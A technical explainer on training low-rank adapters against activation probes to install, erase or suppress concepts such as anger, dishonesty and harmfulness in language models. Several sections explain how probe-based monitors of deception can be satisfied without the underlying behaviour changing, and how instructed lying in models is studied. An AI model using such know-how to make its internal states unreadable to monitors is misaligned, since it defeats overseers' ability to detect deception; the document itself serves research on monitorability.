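# Training adapters against discriminators to shape the internal representations of concepts in neural networks

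## Activations, probes, adapters and the two-player training loop

A neural network that processes text computes long lists of numbers between input and output. Some of those numbers carry information about properties a person would recognise, such as whether a reply is angry or whether a statement is false. Training an adapter against a discriminator is a way to change how the network represents such a property, or concept. The adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The discriminator is a classifier that reads the network's internal numbers and estimates whether the concept is present. Training adjusts the adapter until the discriminator produces the estimate the experimenter wants. Because the adapter changes the numbers the discriminator reads, the experimenter keeps refitting the discriminator during training.

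Most language model training targets the text a model produces. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, gives the reason for training a model's internal representations: a model can produce text that satisfies an output-based objective without having acquired the intended behaviour. *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced the adversarial version of this idea for language models.

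### Activations and probes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a model with seven or eight billion weights. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their results to the position's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, often 4,096 numbers long.

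Each position draws on those before it, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can hold information about the whole prompt. Researchers therefore have to choose which positions to read. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) read the last token of a question about the concept by default, and every token of the response when the target was a behaviour such as lying.

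A probe is a small classifier fitted on activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term for linear classifiers that predict a label from a single layer's output. With two classes, a linear probe computes a score z = w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are fitted numbers, and a positive score means the probe classifies the concept as present. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and wanted to measure the model without changing it, so they blocked the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, from passing out of the probe into the network. Training against a discriminator removes that block, so the classifier's output now affects the network's weights, even if the classifier is identical to a probe.

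The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Before any adapter training, the best linear probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reached 0.88 for harmful completions in Mistral 7B and 0.99 for dishonest ones in Qwen3-14B. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, though that shift could ruin a detector with a fixed threshold.

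A probe measures how conveniently information is laid out in a network, not how much there is. Alain and Bengio pointed out that deeper layers cannot contain more information about the input than the layers feeding them. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Calling a representation "unreadable" therefore means that a particular kind of classifier cannot read it.

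### Why a concept can be a direction

The weights w of a linear probe are a vector in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along that vector. The probe works when examples with the concept lie further along it than examples without the concept. In a classic example from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as though a single direction separated male words from female ones.

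The linear representation hypothesis generalises this pattern. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong version; for instance, several language models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, so Lee and colleagues propose stating each claim for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. Probe accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%.

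In language models, concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness tend to be easiest to read linearly in the middle layers, but the theory that explains linear structure covers only the last layer. Researchers disagree about why this structure arises. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, attribute it to next-token prediction and gradient descent rather than the architecture, while *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that the architecture is responsible. Bartoszcze and colleagues also describe superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If that is right, an adapter that moves activations along one concept's direction will disturb other concepts.

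A probe can find a concept in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as the main limitation of the technique, since a probe only establishes a correlation between activations and a label. A sufficiently flexible probe may also have memorised its training examples. One check is to fit it on random labels and see how much worse it does. Testing whether the network uses a concept requires an intervention, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard one, in which researchers locate the concept's direction, remove it from the activations and measure how the network's performance changes. This is a practical risk for adapter training because an adapter can change whatever the discriminator detects without changing the network's behaviour.

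### Low-rank adapters

The usual adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and uses in its place

W + (α/r)BA

where A and B are thin trainable matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α is a constant that sets the strength of the addition. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, A is 64 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 64, so the adapter has 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 weights, about 3% of the original. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the figure drops to 65,536.

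A compresses the 4,096 input numbers to 64, and B expands those 64 to the size of the output. The adapter can therefore respond to only 64 independent directions in its input, and its output can vary along only 64. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a low-rank update like this is enough to adapt a trained network, and they found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3.

B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first and the first discriminator receives the original network's activations. After training, engineers can add BA to W, which makes the adapted network as fast as the original, and can later subtract BA to recover the original. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. The September 2026 study put adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of every layer, with r = 64 and α = 128, so the factor α/r was 2.

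### The two-player loop

The training scheme comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced for generating images and other data. A GAN has a generator G, which turns random noise z into a sample, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that a sample x came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared G to counterfeiters and D to police. D is trained to maximise, and G to minimise, E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where E denotes an average. Training alternates between the two, with one or more updates of D for each update of G. In the ideal case, G matches the real data distribution and D's best output is ½ for every sample. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training G too long without updating D can make G produce nearly the same sample for many values of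 z.

In the method described here, the language model with its adapter takes the generator's place, and what it generates, for this purpose, is activations. Prompts replace the noise. The discriminator classifies activations by concept rather than sorting real samples from fake ones. The loop has four steps:

1. Run the adapted network on labelled examples, with and without the concept, and collect activations at the chosen layers.
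2. Fit the discriminator to tell the two groups apart, holding the adapter fixed.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed, pass activations through it, and send the gradient of its output back into the network to update the adapter.
4. Repeat, because the activations have now moved and the discriminator is out of date.

The analogy with a GAN is imperfect. Both groups of activations come from the network under training, so the examples that define the concept change during training, unlike a GAN's real data, which stay fixed. The ratio of updates can also be very different. Goodfellow and colleagues made one discriminator update per generator update in their experiments. The September 2026 study updated its single linear probe 2,000 times for each adapter update, which is practical when the probe has only a few thousand weights. Activations are also an intermediate product, unlike the images a GAN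 generates. The experimenter changes them so that the later layers do something different.

### What the adapter's loss favours

The same loop serves three aims, depending on which discriminator output lowers the adapter's loss (the number that training drives down).

When the goal is to make a concept present, the adapter's loss falls as the discriminator becomes more confident that every input shows the concept. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with anger, using a set of neutral prompts and a second set that adds an instruction to respond angrily to the same prompts. Their adapter learns to produce "angry" activations for both sets, so the model answers angrily without the instruction.

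Training can make a concept unreadable by using a loss that falls as the discriminator loses the ability to tell the groups apart. For example, an employer might want a network that screens job applications to contain no information about the applicant's gender. The target should be an AUROC of 0.5, not lower, because a discriminator that is always wrong becomes perfect when its predictions are reversed. A common method is gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient as it passes back into the network.

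To reduce an undesired behaviour, the experimenter uses a loss that falls as the score moves to the "absent" side. This resembles installing the opposite concept, but the experimenter usually wants the original concept to stay readable so that a monitor can still catch lapses. The September 2026 study trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty in this way. Afterwards, probes fitted from scratch on the trained model separated honest from dishonest completions at an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The same result would be a failure in an erasure experiment, which aims to make the concept unreadable.

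A low AUROC is just as ambiguous unless the training aim is stated. Zhang and colleagues allow training to stop once the discriminator can no longer separate the two sets of prompts. In the anger example, this happens because anger is now present in both sets, so the discriminator has no calm examples left.

### The contrast with steering vectors

A simpler way to act on a concept's direction is to add it to the model's activations, which is called steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing a concept, computing a vector for it (for instance, the difference between activations on "truthful" and "deceptive" prompts), and adding that vector to the activations at certain layers while the model writes. No weights change, and the user can switch the effect off at any time. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering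 for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) adds that such methods can work with few examples and allow a different strength for each request.

The drawback, which Zou and colleagues had already noted in 2023, is that a fixed vector shifts the activations in the same way for every input. They tried two remedies. One computes a fresh vector for each input by running the model on it under two contrasting prompts and taking the difference in activations, which works better but requires extra computation every time the model is used. The other trains a LoRA adapter to imitate the addition. For each training example, they take the frozen model's activation, add the scaled vector, and penalise the adapter for the distance between its own activation and that sum. The adapter therefore has an exact target, computed in advance from the original model. When an adapter is trained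 against a discriminator, the activation has no exact target and only has to fall on the right side of a boundary, which moves as the network changes.

Zhang and colleagues thought a single vector was too fragile because it can overfit the few examples it comes from, depends on carefully chosen settings, and can damage the model's general performance. They also doubted that one vector could capture the whole difference between two sets of activations, so they trained a small neural network to learn the difference instead. A classifier fitted only once had a similar weakness, so they refitted it. It can rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but shift easily without any change in what the label stands for.

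The comparisons so far favour adapters. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-2 7B chose the right answer 30% of the time unaided, 37% with an earlier steering method called inference-time intervention, and 52% with their adapter. In the September 2026 study, adapters trained against refitted probes gave Mistral 7B a better balance of low harmfulness and retained ability than steering did, at every size of training set. Neither result shows that the steering vector's fragility caused the difference. An adapter can vary its effect with the input, using hundreds of thousands of weights in each matrix, so it might have outperformed even a perfectly robust vector.

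## How the target concept is defined by data

Steering vectors and discriminators are both derived from labelled examples, so any flaw in the labels affects both. The flaw can do more damage in adapter training, because every step adjusts the weights further towards whatever property the labels happen to mark.

### The judge function and its substitutes

Zhang and colleagues begin with an ideal judge function. For a given concept, J(s) is 1 if the response s shows the concept and 0 if it does not, so J is 1 for an angry reply when the concept is anger. The opposite concept has the judge 1 − J(s). If M is the model, θ its weights and D the distribution of prompts x that users might send, the goal is to choose θ to maximise

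E[J(M(x))] for x drawn from D,

which is the share of prompts that receive a response showing the concept.

Nobody can compute this, because D is unknown and J would require a perfect judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace both with sets of prompts. The anti-target inputs, which do not normally elicit the concept, stand in for D. The target inputs, which do elicit it, provide examples of the concept. Ideally J would be 1 for every response to a target input, but they require only that J be higher on average for the target inputs than for the anti-target inputs.

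In the anger example, the anti-target inputs are neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning commute, and the target inputs are the same prompts with "respond in an angry manner" appended. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to write the prompts and find that about 100 per set are enough. J plays no part in the training. An example counts as angry if it came from the target set, whether or not the model's reply was angry.

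The weaker condition allows many examples to be mislabelled. Suppose the neutral prompts draw angry replies 1% of the time and the extended prompts 30% of the time. The condition holds, but 70% of the examples labelled angry lead to calm replies. Even if the model always complied, the two sets would differ in more than anger, because every extended prompt is longer and ends with an instruction about manner. A discriminator could separate the sets perfectly by detecting only the extra instruction.

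For truthfulness, Zhang and colleagues drew 500 instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, split them randomly into two halves, and added "Please give a truthful answer" before each instruction in one half. The random split balances topics only on average, whereas the anger design matches them exactly. In both designs, the two sets also differ in the added instruction itself.

### Three sources of labels

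Contrasting prompts are easy to produce and allow tight control over the response. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) supplied the same factual statement as Gemma 2 9B's response to two system prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They dropped the statement's last five tokens so that the activations came from before it became clear whether the statement was true or false, and the label therefore could not be inferred from the words of the response.

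That leaves everything the system prompt changes, and the prompt's wording matters a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompt pairs, facts, token selections and layers. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. The default pair scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, but this is probably optimistic because the researchers picked the pair after seeing the results. They conclude that deception is several different properties and that a probe should match the kind its user is worried about.

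Labelled completions come closer to J, because the label applies to a response. For harmfulness, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used 750 harmful and 750 benign completions from BeaverTails, a dataset with safety annotations. It sampled the two groups independently, so the prompts differ too, and a discriminator can use the prompt's topic as a clue. For one comparison, it kept only prompts that had both a harmful and a benign completion, which removes that clue. Another mismatch remains because the discriminator learns from fixed dataset text, while the adapter's loss depends on the discriminator's scores for text that the model writes during training.

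*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) avoids this mismatch by labelling the model's own responses. An automatic toxicity classifier scores each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring 0.5 or above are labelled toxic. This is much cheaper than human annotation, but the classifier's mistakes become part of the concept's definition. The threshold also gives opposite labels to responses with nearly identical scores, such as 0.49 and 0.51.

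Attributes of the writer fit the judge function least well, because J takes a text as its input and the text may not determine whether a man or a woman wrote it. For age and gender, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) used tweets from 436 people whom annotators had labeled using profiles, names and photographs. Each person contributed up to 1,000 tweets, all with the same label, so a classifier could learn the habits of individuals. For race, the paper used labels that an earlier project had predicted from the writer's location and the words in the tweet. Those labels track dialect, which helps explain why a classifier trained directly on the text recovered race with 83.9% accuracy but gender with only 67.7%, where chance was 50%.

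Author labels can also correlate with task labels. Elazar and Goldberg built a dataset in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. A classifier could predict gender in this dataset with 80% accuracy by detecting only sentiment, so they tested for gender on balanced data.

Later work kept the same kinds of labels. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, trained adapters to remove race from representations of tweets, using dialect-based labels that they call artificial. They also used about 430,000 biographies with names, pronouns and other obvious indications of gender removed. A classifier could still recover gender with 67% balanced accuracy from a network trained on these biographies to predict occupation, so the deleted words did not contain all the information about gender.

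### Which tokens and layers to read

A completion has many tokens but usually only one label. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to combine token scores into one: average them, take the highest, use only the last, or take the highest average over a short window. Averaging can hide one harmful sentence in a long completion, while taking the highest score lets a single odd token determine the result.

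The alternative is to train on every token separately and give each one the label of its whole completion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which develops probes that flag harmful exchanges while a model is still writing, points out that this causes a problem when two exchanges share a harmless opening and one later turns harmful. The same opening activations are then labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. If p is the discriminator's estimated probability of harm, the usual loss for the pair is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the estimate towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

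*Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses this problem by averaging scores over a window of 16 tokens, so that one high score cannot dominate, and by weighting each token's loss in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a token scoring −4 has about 0.03% of the weight of a token scoring +4 in the same exchange. The discriminator can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no increase in loss. Each change improved detection, and using both worked best.

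The September 2026 study gave all completion tokens equal weight. After training, an adapted model answered a request about a bomb with a harmless recipe, and a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers interpret this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the high scores may simply result from tokens inheriting the labels of their completions. If "bomb" appears mostly in harmful completions, a probe trained equally on every token will learn to flag the word.

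The choice of layers varies widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues read the last token in the last five layers. The September 2026 study read layer 19 for harmfulness and layers 20 to 35 for dishonesty. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation). In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe that read all layers beat probes that read fewer.

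Cross-validation helps choose a layer only when the layers perform differently on the available data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) estimated the best layer for detecting deception in the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, with a 95% confidence interval from layer 9 to layer 61. This interval gives little reason to prefer one layer over another, but the choice mattered a lot once the style of the answers changed.

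### When the labels mark a different property

Kumar asked Gemma 3 models of four sizes 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and the other for deliberately false ones. Probes at the last token of the response separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. However, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the model answered correctly despite the instruction. In the 27B model, the probe scored 1.000 on the successful lies and 0.998 on the correct answers given under the same prompt, which a lie detector should have treated as honest. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the state the prompt induces, which could be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the instruction.

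Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate speech and sarcasm. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and to 0.485, roughly chance, in the 27B model. Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data produced means of 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four.

Stylistic variety explains only part of this improvement. In the second experiment, Kumar also reselected the layer for the 27B model, moving from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe trained without any stylistic variants averaged 0.921 on the four held-out styles at layer 34, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Adding the variants raised the average by another 0.06. The variants also don't resolve the original ambiguity, and Kumar thinks the improved probe is more likely to be a more robust detector of the prompt than a detector of deception.

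Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates a similar ambiguity in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials, however many there are, could be tracking either one. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1.

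In a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied on every rival trial, truth probes fitted on ally trials scored an average of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

The comparison is limited because the mixed probes had about twice as many training examples and may have detected a stored copy of the bit, which appears in the prompt. Jayabahu tested the second possibility by making the model infer the bit from a comparison of two numbers. In a Gemma 2 9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying from the prompt. However, this model deceived less reliably than the one in the main experiment.

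Jayabahu also fitted a new ally-only probe for each variant of the system prompt while keeping the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed. For one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe carried over from a reference prompt scored 0.986. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. A discriminator that researchers refit during training could therefore switch from detecting one property to detecting another between rounds without any drop in its validation accuracy.

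The token position at which activations are read can also determine which property a label picks out. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal coincide in most data. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also included harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request. In all three models, activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by harmfulness. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped mainly by refusal, though in Llama 2 only in later layers. The directions for the two concepts were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

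Steering with either direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it.

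A discriminator trained on harmful and harmless prompts may learn to detect refusal rather than harmfulness if it uses the model's representations at the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used the last token's representation in their safety experiments, with prompts labeled malicious or normal.

### What this means for the adapter

How much a mislabelled concept matters depends on the aim of training. If the aim is to install anger, a discriminator that detects the instruction to be angry is tolerable, because the experimenter wants the model to behave as if the instruction were there. If the aim is to reduce dishonesty, the adapter could satisfy a discriminator that detects instructions by making the model's activations resemble those under a prompt to be honest, even when the answer is dishonest. An adapter trained to remove race, as defined by dialect, may hide dialect while leaving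 other traces of race.

Imperfect labels can still be useful. In the September 2026 study, probes fitted on examples of instructed deception were almost perfect on similar examples but reached an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK. Training against a linear probe with those labels still raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK from 0.47 to 0.63. The harmfulness labels, however, marked harmful content without defining refusal as the desired alternative, and the selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests.

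A sound contrast set should pass these checks:

- **Compliance.** Judge a sample of responses from both sets and report how often each shows the concept. Report results separately for examples where the model did not follow the instruction.
- **Matched inputs.** Use the same prompts on both sides. If one side has an added instruction, give the other side an unrelated instruction of similar length.
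- **Disagreement.** List the other properties that could explain the labels, then include examples where they come apart, such as harmless requests that the model refuses or correct answers under a deceptive prompt.
- **Style.** Vary the style within both classes and keep some styles for testing only.
- **Author labels.** Balance the attribute within each task class, and keep all texts by one person on the same side of the split between training and test data.
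- **Position.** Choose tokens and layers by their performance on the disagreement cases and unfamiliar styles, since ordinary validation data may not separate good choices from bad ones.
- **Independent data.** Test the discriminator on examples of the concept that someone collected in a different way, including text the model wrote itself.
- **Refitting.** Repeat the disagreement test each time the discriminator changes, and score an earlier, frozen copy on the same examples.

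## What the discriminator computes and what gradient the adapter receives

The labels affect the adapter only through the discriminator. Training the discriminator on them produces a function that assigns a score z to any activation h. The adapter's training signal comes from the gradient of z with respect to h, which is how much z would change if h moved slightly in each direction. A discriminator can therefore classify activations well but still give the adapter a poor training signal.

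In this section, a positive z means that the discriminator assigns an activation to the unwanted class, such as harmful text. When the aim is to install a concept, the unwanted class consists of activations that lack the concept.

### Forms of discriminator

The simplest discriminator is the linear score z = w·h + b. Its gradient with respect to h is w at every activation, so it pushes all activations in the same direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* first divides h by the root-mean-square length of the original model's activations at that layer. This divisor stays fixed during training, so the scores change if training makes the activations longer or shorter.

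Zhang and colleagues use a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. Its score has the form

z = v·g(Fh + f) + c

where F is a matrix with 512 rows, f, v and c are further fitted numbers, and g is a simple non-linear function. A common choice for g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If h joins the activations of five layers end to end, it has 20,480 numbers and F has about 10.5 million weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe on one layer. The slope now depends on h, because each hidden unit contributes its own direction and may be active for some inputs and not others.

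A third form computes sparse features φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e) and then a linear score on them, z = w·φ(h) + b. This is also a two-layer network, but a penalty on the sum of the features keeps most of them at zero for any given activation. A feature at zero passes no gradient, so the adapter receives gradient only through the active features.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, used such features because a single direction often responds to several unrelated concepts. They combined them with a set of K linear probes:

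z_k(h) = w_k·φ(h) + b_k, for k = 1, …, K

The discriminator flags an activation if any of the K scores z_k is positive. Each condition z_k ≤ 0 defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The safe region is the intersection of all K half-spaces, a polytope whose flat boundaries are called facets. In two dimensions with K = 5, it could be a pentagon. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) writes the same region with thresholds ξ_k in place of −b_k.

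Non-linear features make the boundaries curved in the space of h, although they are still flat in the space of φ(h). With linear features (φ(h) = h), the 16 probes in the September 2026 study cannot enclose a bounded region in 4,096 dimensions, so activations can satisfy every constraint and still lie arbitrarily far from any activation the original model produces.

Several facets can cover a concept that has several forms. Chen and colleagues gave their discriminator only safe and unsafe labels, yet one facet came to respond mainly to bullying and another to sexual content. But many facets stayed inactive, and classification accuracy stopped improving at around 30 facets.

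### Losses for fitting the discriminator

The cross-entropy loss uses the probability of the unwanted class, u = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is −log u for an unwanted example and −log(1 − u) for a wanted one. Zhang and colleagues average the loss over the activations from both sets of prompts.

The hinge loss works on the score directly. With y = +1 for unwanted examples and y = −1 for wanted ones, each example costs

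max(0, 1 − yz)

which is zero once the example lies on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of 1.

When a linear probe separates the classes perfectly, doubling w and b leaves every classification unchanged but lowers the cross-entropy, so the weights can grow without limit, whereas the hinge loss can reach zero with finite weights. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this growth by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and choosing λ on validation data. The size of w matters more in adapter training than in ordinary probing, because the gradient that reaches the activations is proportional to w.

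A polytope needs an asymmetric loss because a safe activation must satisfy every constraint, while an unsafe one need violate only one. In the September 2026 study, each token from a benign completion adds the sum over k of max(0, 1 + z_k) to the loss. Each token from a harmful completion is assigned to a single probe, k*, and adds 2·max(0, 1 − z_k*). The assignment rule, adapted from Chen and colleagues, encourages the tokens to spread across the probes. Refits during training change only w_k and b_k, so a refitted polytope still depends on features that the encoder learned from the original model.

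### How the gradient reaches the adapter

For the adapter's update, Zhang and colleagues average −log(1 − u) over all prompts, including those that already elicit the target concept. The September 2026 study averages the following over the tokens of completions that the current model has just written, for eight prompts from each class:

max(0, 1 + z_1) + … + max(0, 1 + z_K)

It adds a KL anchor, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on ordinary instructions. With one probe, K = 1.

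If θ stands for the adapter's weights and L for the discriminator's part of the loss, the chain rule gives, for a single score,

∂L/∂θ = Σ_t (∂L/∂z_t) · (∂z_t/∂h_t) · (∂h_t/∂θ)

where t runs over the positions read. The first factor is a number that sets how hard to push. The second is a direction in activation space, which for a linear probe is w. The third describes how each adapter weight affects the activation. With K probes, each violated constraint adds its own w_k (passed back through the features, if there are any), so two tokens that violate different constraints receive different pushes.

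Holding the discriminator fixed means the optimiser doesn't change its weights during this step. The gradient still passes through them, as the second factor shows. In code, the experimenter marks the discriminator's weights as untrainable but keeps the connection between its input and the language model.

Only adapter weights that influence h receive this gradient. In the September 2026 study's harmfulness runs, the probe read activations at layer 19, so adapters after that layer learned only from the KL anchor. Each completion is also held fixed when the gradient is computed, because choosing a token is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. The update changes how the model represents text it has already written, and this changes its next completions because later layers work from the altered activations.

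### One activation under three losses

If an unwanted activation has z = 3, the discriminator assigns the unwanted class a probability of u = 0.953. The experimenter could update the adapter in three ways.

- **Minimise the negative log-probability of the wanted class.** The loss is −log(1 − u) = log(1 + e^z), and its derivative with respect to z is u, or 0.953.
- **Reverse the discriminator's own loss.** The discriminator minimises −log u, so the adapter minimises log u. The derivative is 1 − u, or 0.047.
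- **Use the hinge loss.** The derivative of max(0, 1 + z) is 1 until z falls to −1, and 0 after that.

All three derivatives are positive, so gradient descent lowers z in each case, but the strength of the push varies with the score:

| Score z | Negative log-probability | Reversed loss | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0 |

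At z = 3, the gradient of the first loss is about 20 times as large as that of the second, reversed loss (the ratio is e^z). The reversed loss has its weakest gradient on the activations that most need to move. Its derivative approaches 1 as they move past the boundary, so it trains the adapter to make the discriminator confidently wrong rather than unsure. The gradient of the first loss shrinks gradually once the discriminator rates the wanted class as more likely, and the gradient of the hinge loss is zero beyond the margin.

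Goodfellow and colleagues had the same problem with GANs. Early in training, the discriminator easily rejects generated samples, so the generator's original loss is nearly flat. They proposed training the generator to maximise the log-probability that the discriminator assigns to its samples being real, which later work calls the non-saturating loss. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still calls it the usual choice in practice. Zhang and colleagues use this form for their adapter loss.

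Both central studies used versions of Adam, which reduces this contrast by dividing each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If every gradient shrank by a factor of 20, the steps would be almost the same length. But under the reversed loss, an activation at z = −3 would still count 20 times as much as one at z = 3 in the same batch. The KL anchor could also outweigh a weak discriminator gradient.

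The choice between hinge and cross-entropy seems to matter less. The September 2026 study tried both as the adapter's loss on Mistral 7B, with a linear probe and with a polytope, and found very similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability. It suggests this is because cross-entropy gradients on already safe tokens are too small to matter. That explanation fits a token at z = −3, but a token that has just met the margin still receives a gradient of 0.27.

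### What an ideal discriminator measures

Suppose wanted activations have density p(h), unwanted ones have density q(h), and the discriminator sees equal numbers of each. Write D(h) = 1 − u for the probability it gives the wanted class. The original adversarial objective, which the discriminator maximises, is

V = E_p[log D(h)] + E_q[log(1 − D(h))] = ∫ [p(h) log D(h) + q(h) log(1 − D(h))] dh.

If D can be any function, its value at each h can be chosen separately. Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives

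D*(h) = p(h) / (p(h) + q(h)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that D* is the Bayes classifier, the best possible rule for deciding which group a sample came from. The corresponding score is z* = log(q/p). For example, where unwanted activations are three times as dense as wanted ones, D* is 0.25 and z* is about 1.10.

To find the value of the objective at D*, let m = (p + q)/2 be the average of the two densities. Then D* = p/(2m) and 1 − D* = q/(2m), so

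V* = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p, q).

KL(p‖m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the two KL terms. JSD is 0 only when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they don't overlap. An adapter that lowers V* therefore makes the two groups of activations more alike. We can treat D* as fixed when computing the adapter's gradient, because D* maximizes V, so small changes to D* have no first-order effect on V.

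This result applies to the original objective, where the adapter reverses the discriminator's loss. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that with an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating loss instead follows the gradient of KL(q‖p) − 2·JSD(p, q). The negative JSD term would, on its own, push the distributions apart. The KL term is large when generated samples fall where real ones are rare, but small when they miss part of the real variety. For an adapter, this would favour moving activations to typical examples of the wanted class without reproducing its full range. The theorem is only a rough guide here because it assumes that p stays fixed, whereas both groups can move during adapter training.

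In the ideal case, training converges when the two groups coincide, because z* is then 0 everywhere and has no slope, so the adapter receives no gradient. At that point the loss of Zhang and colleagues is log 2, about 0.693 per example, whether both groups show the wanted concept or neither does.

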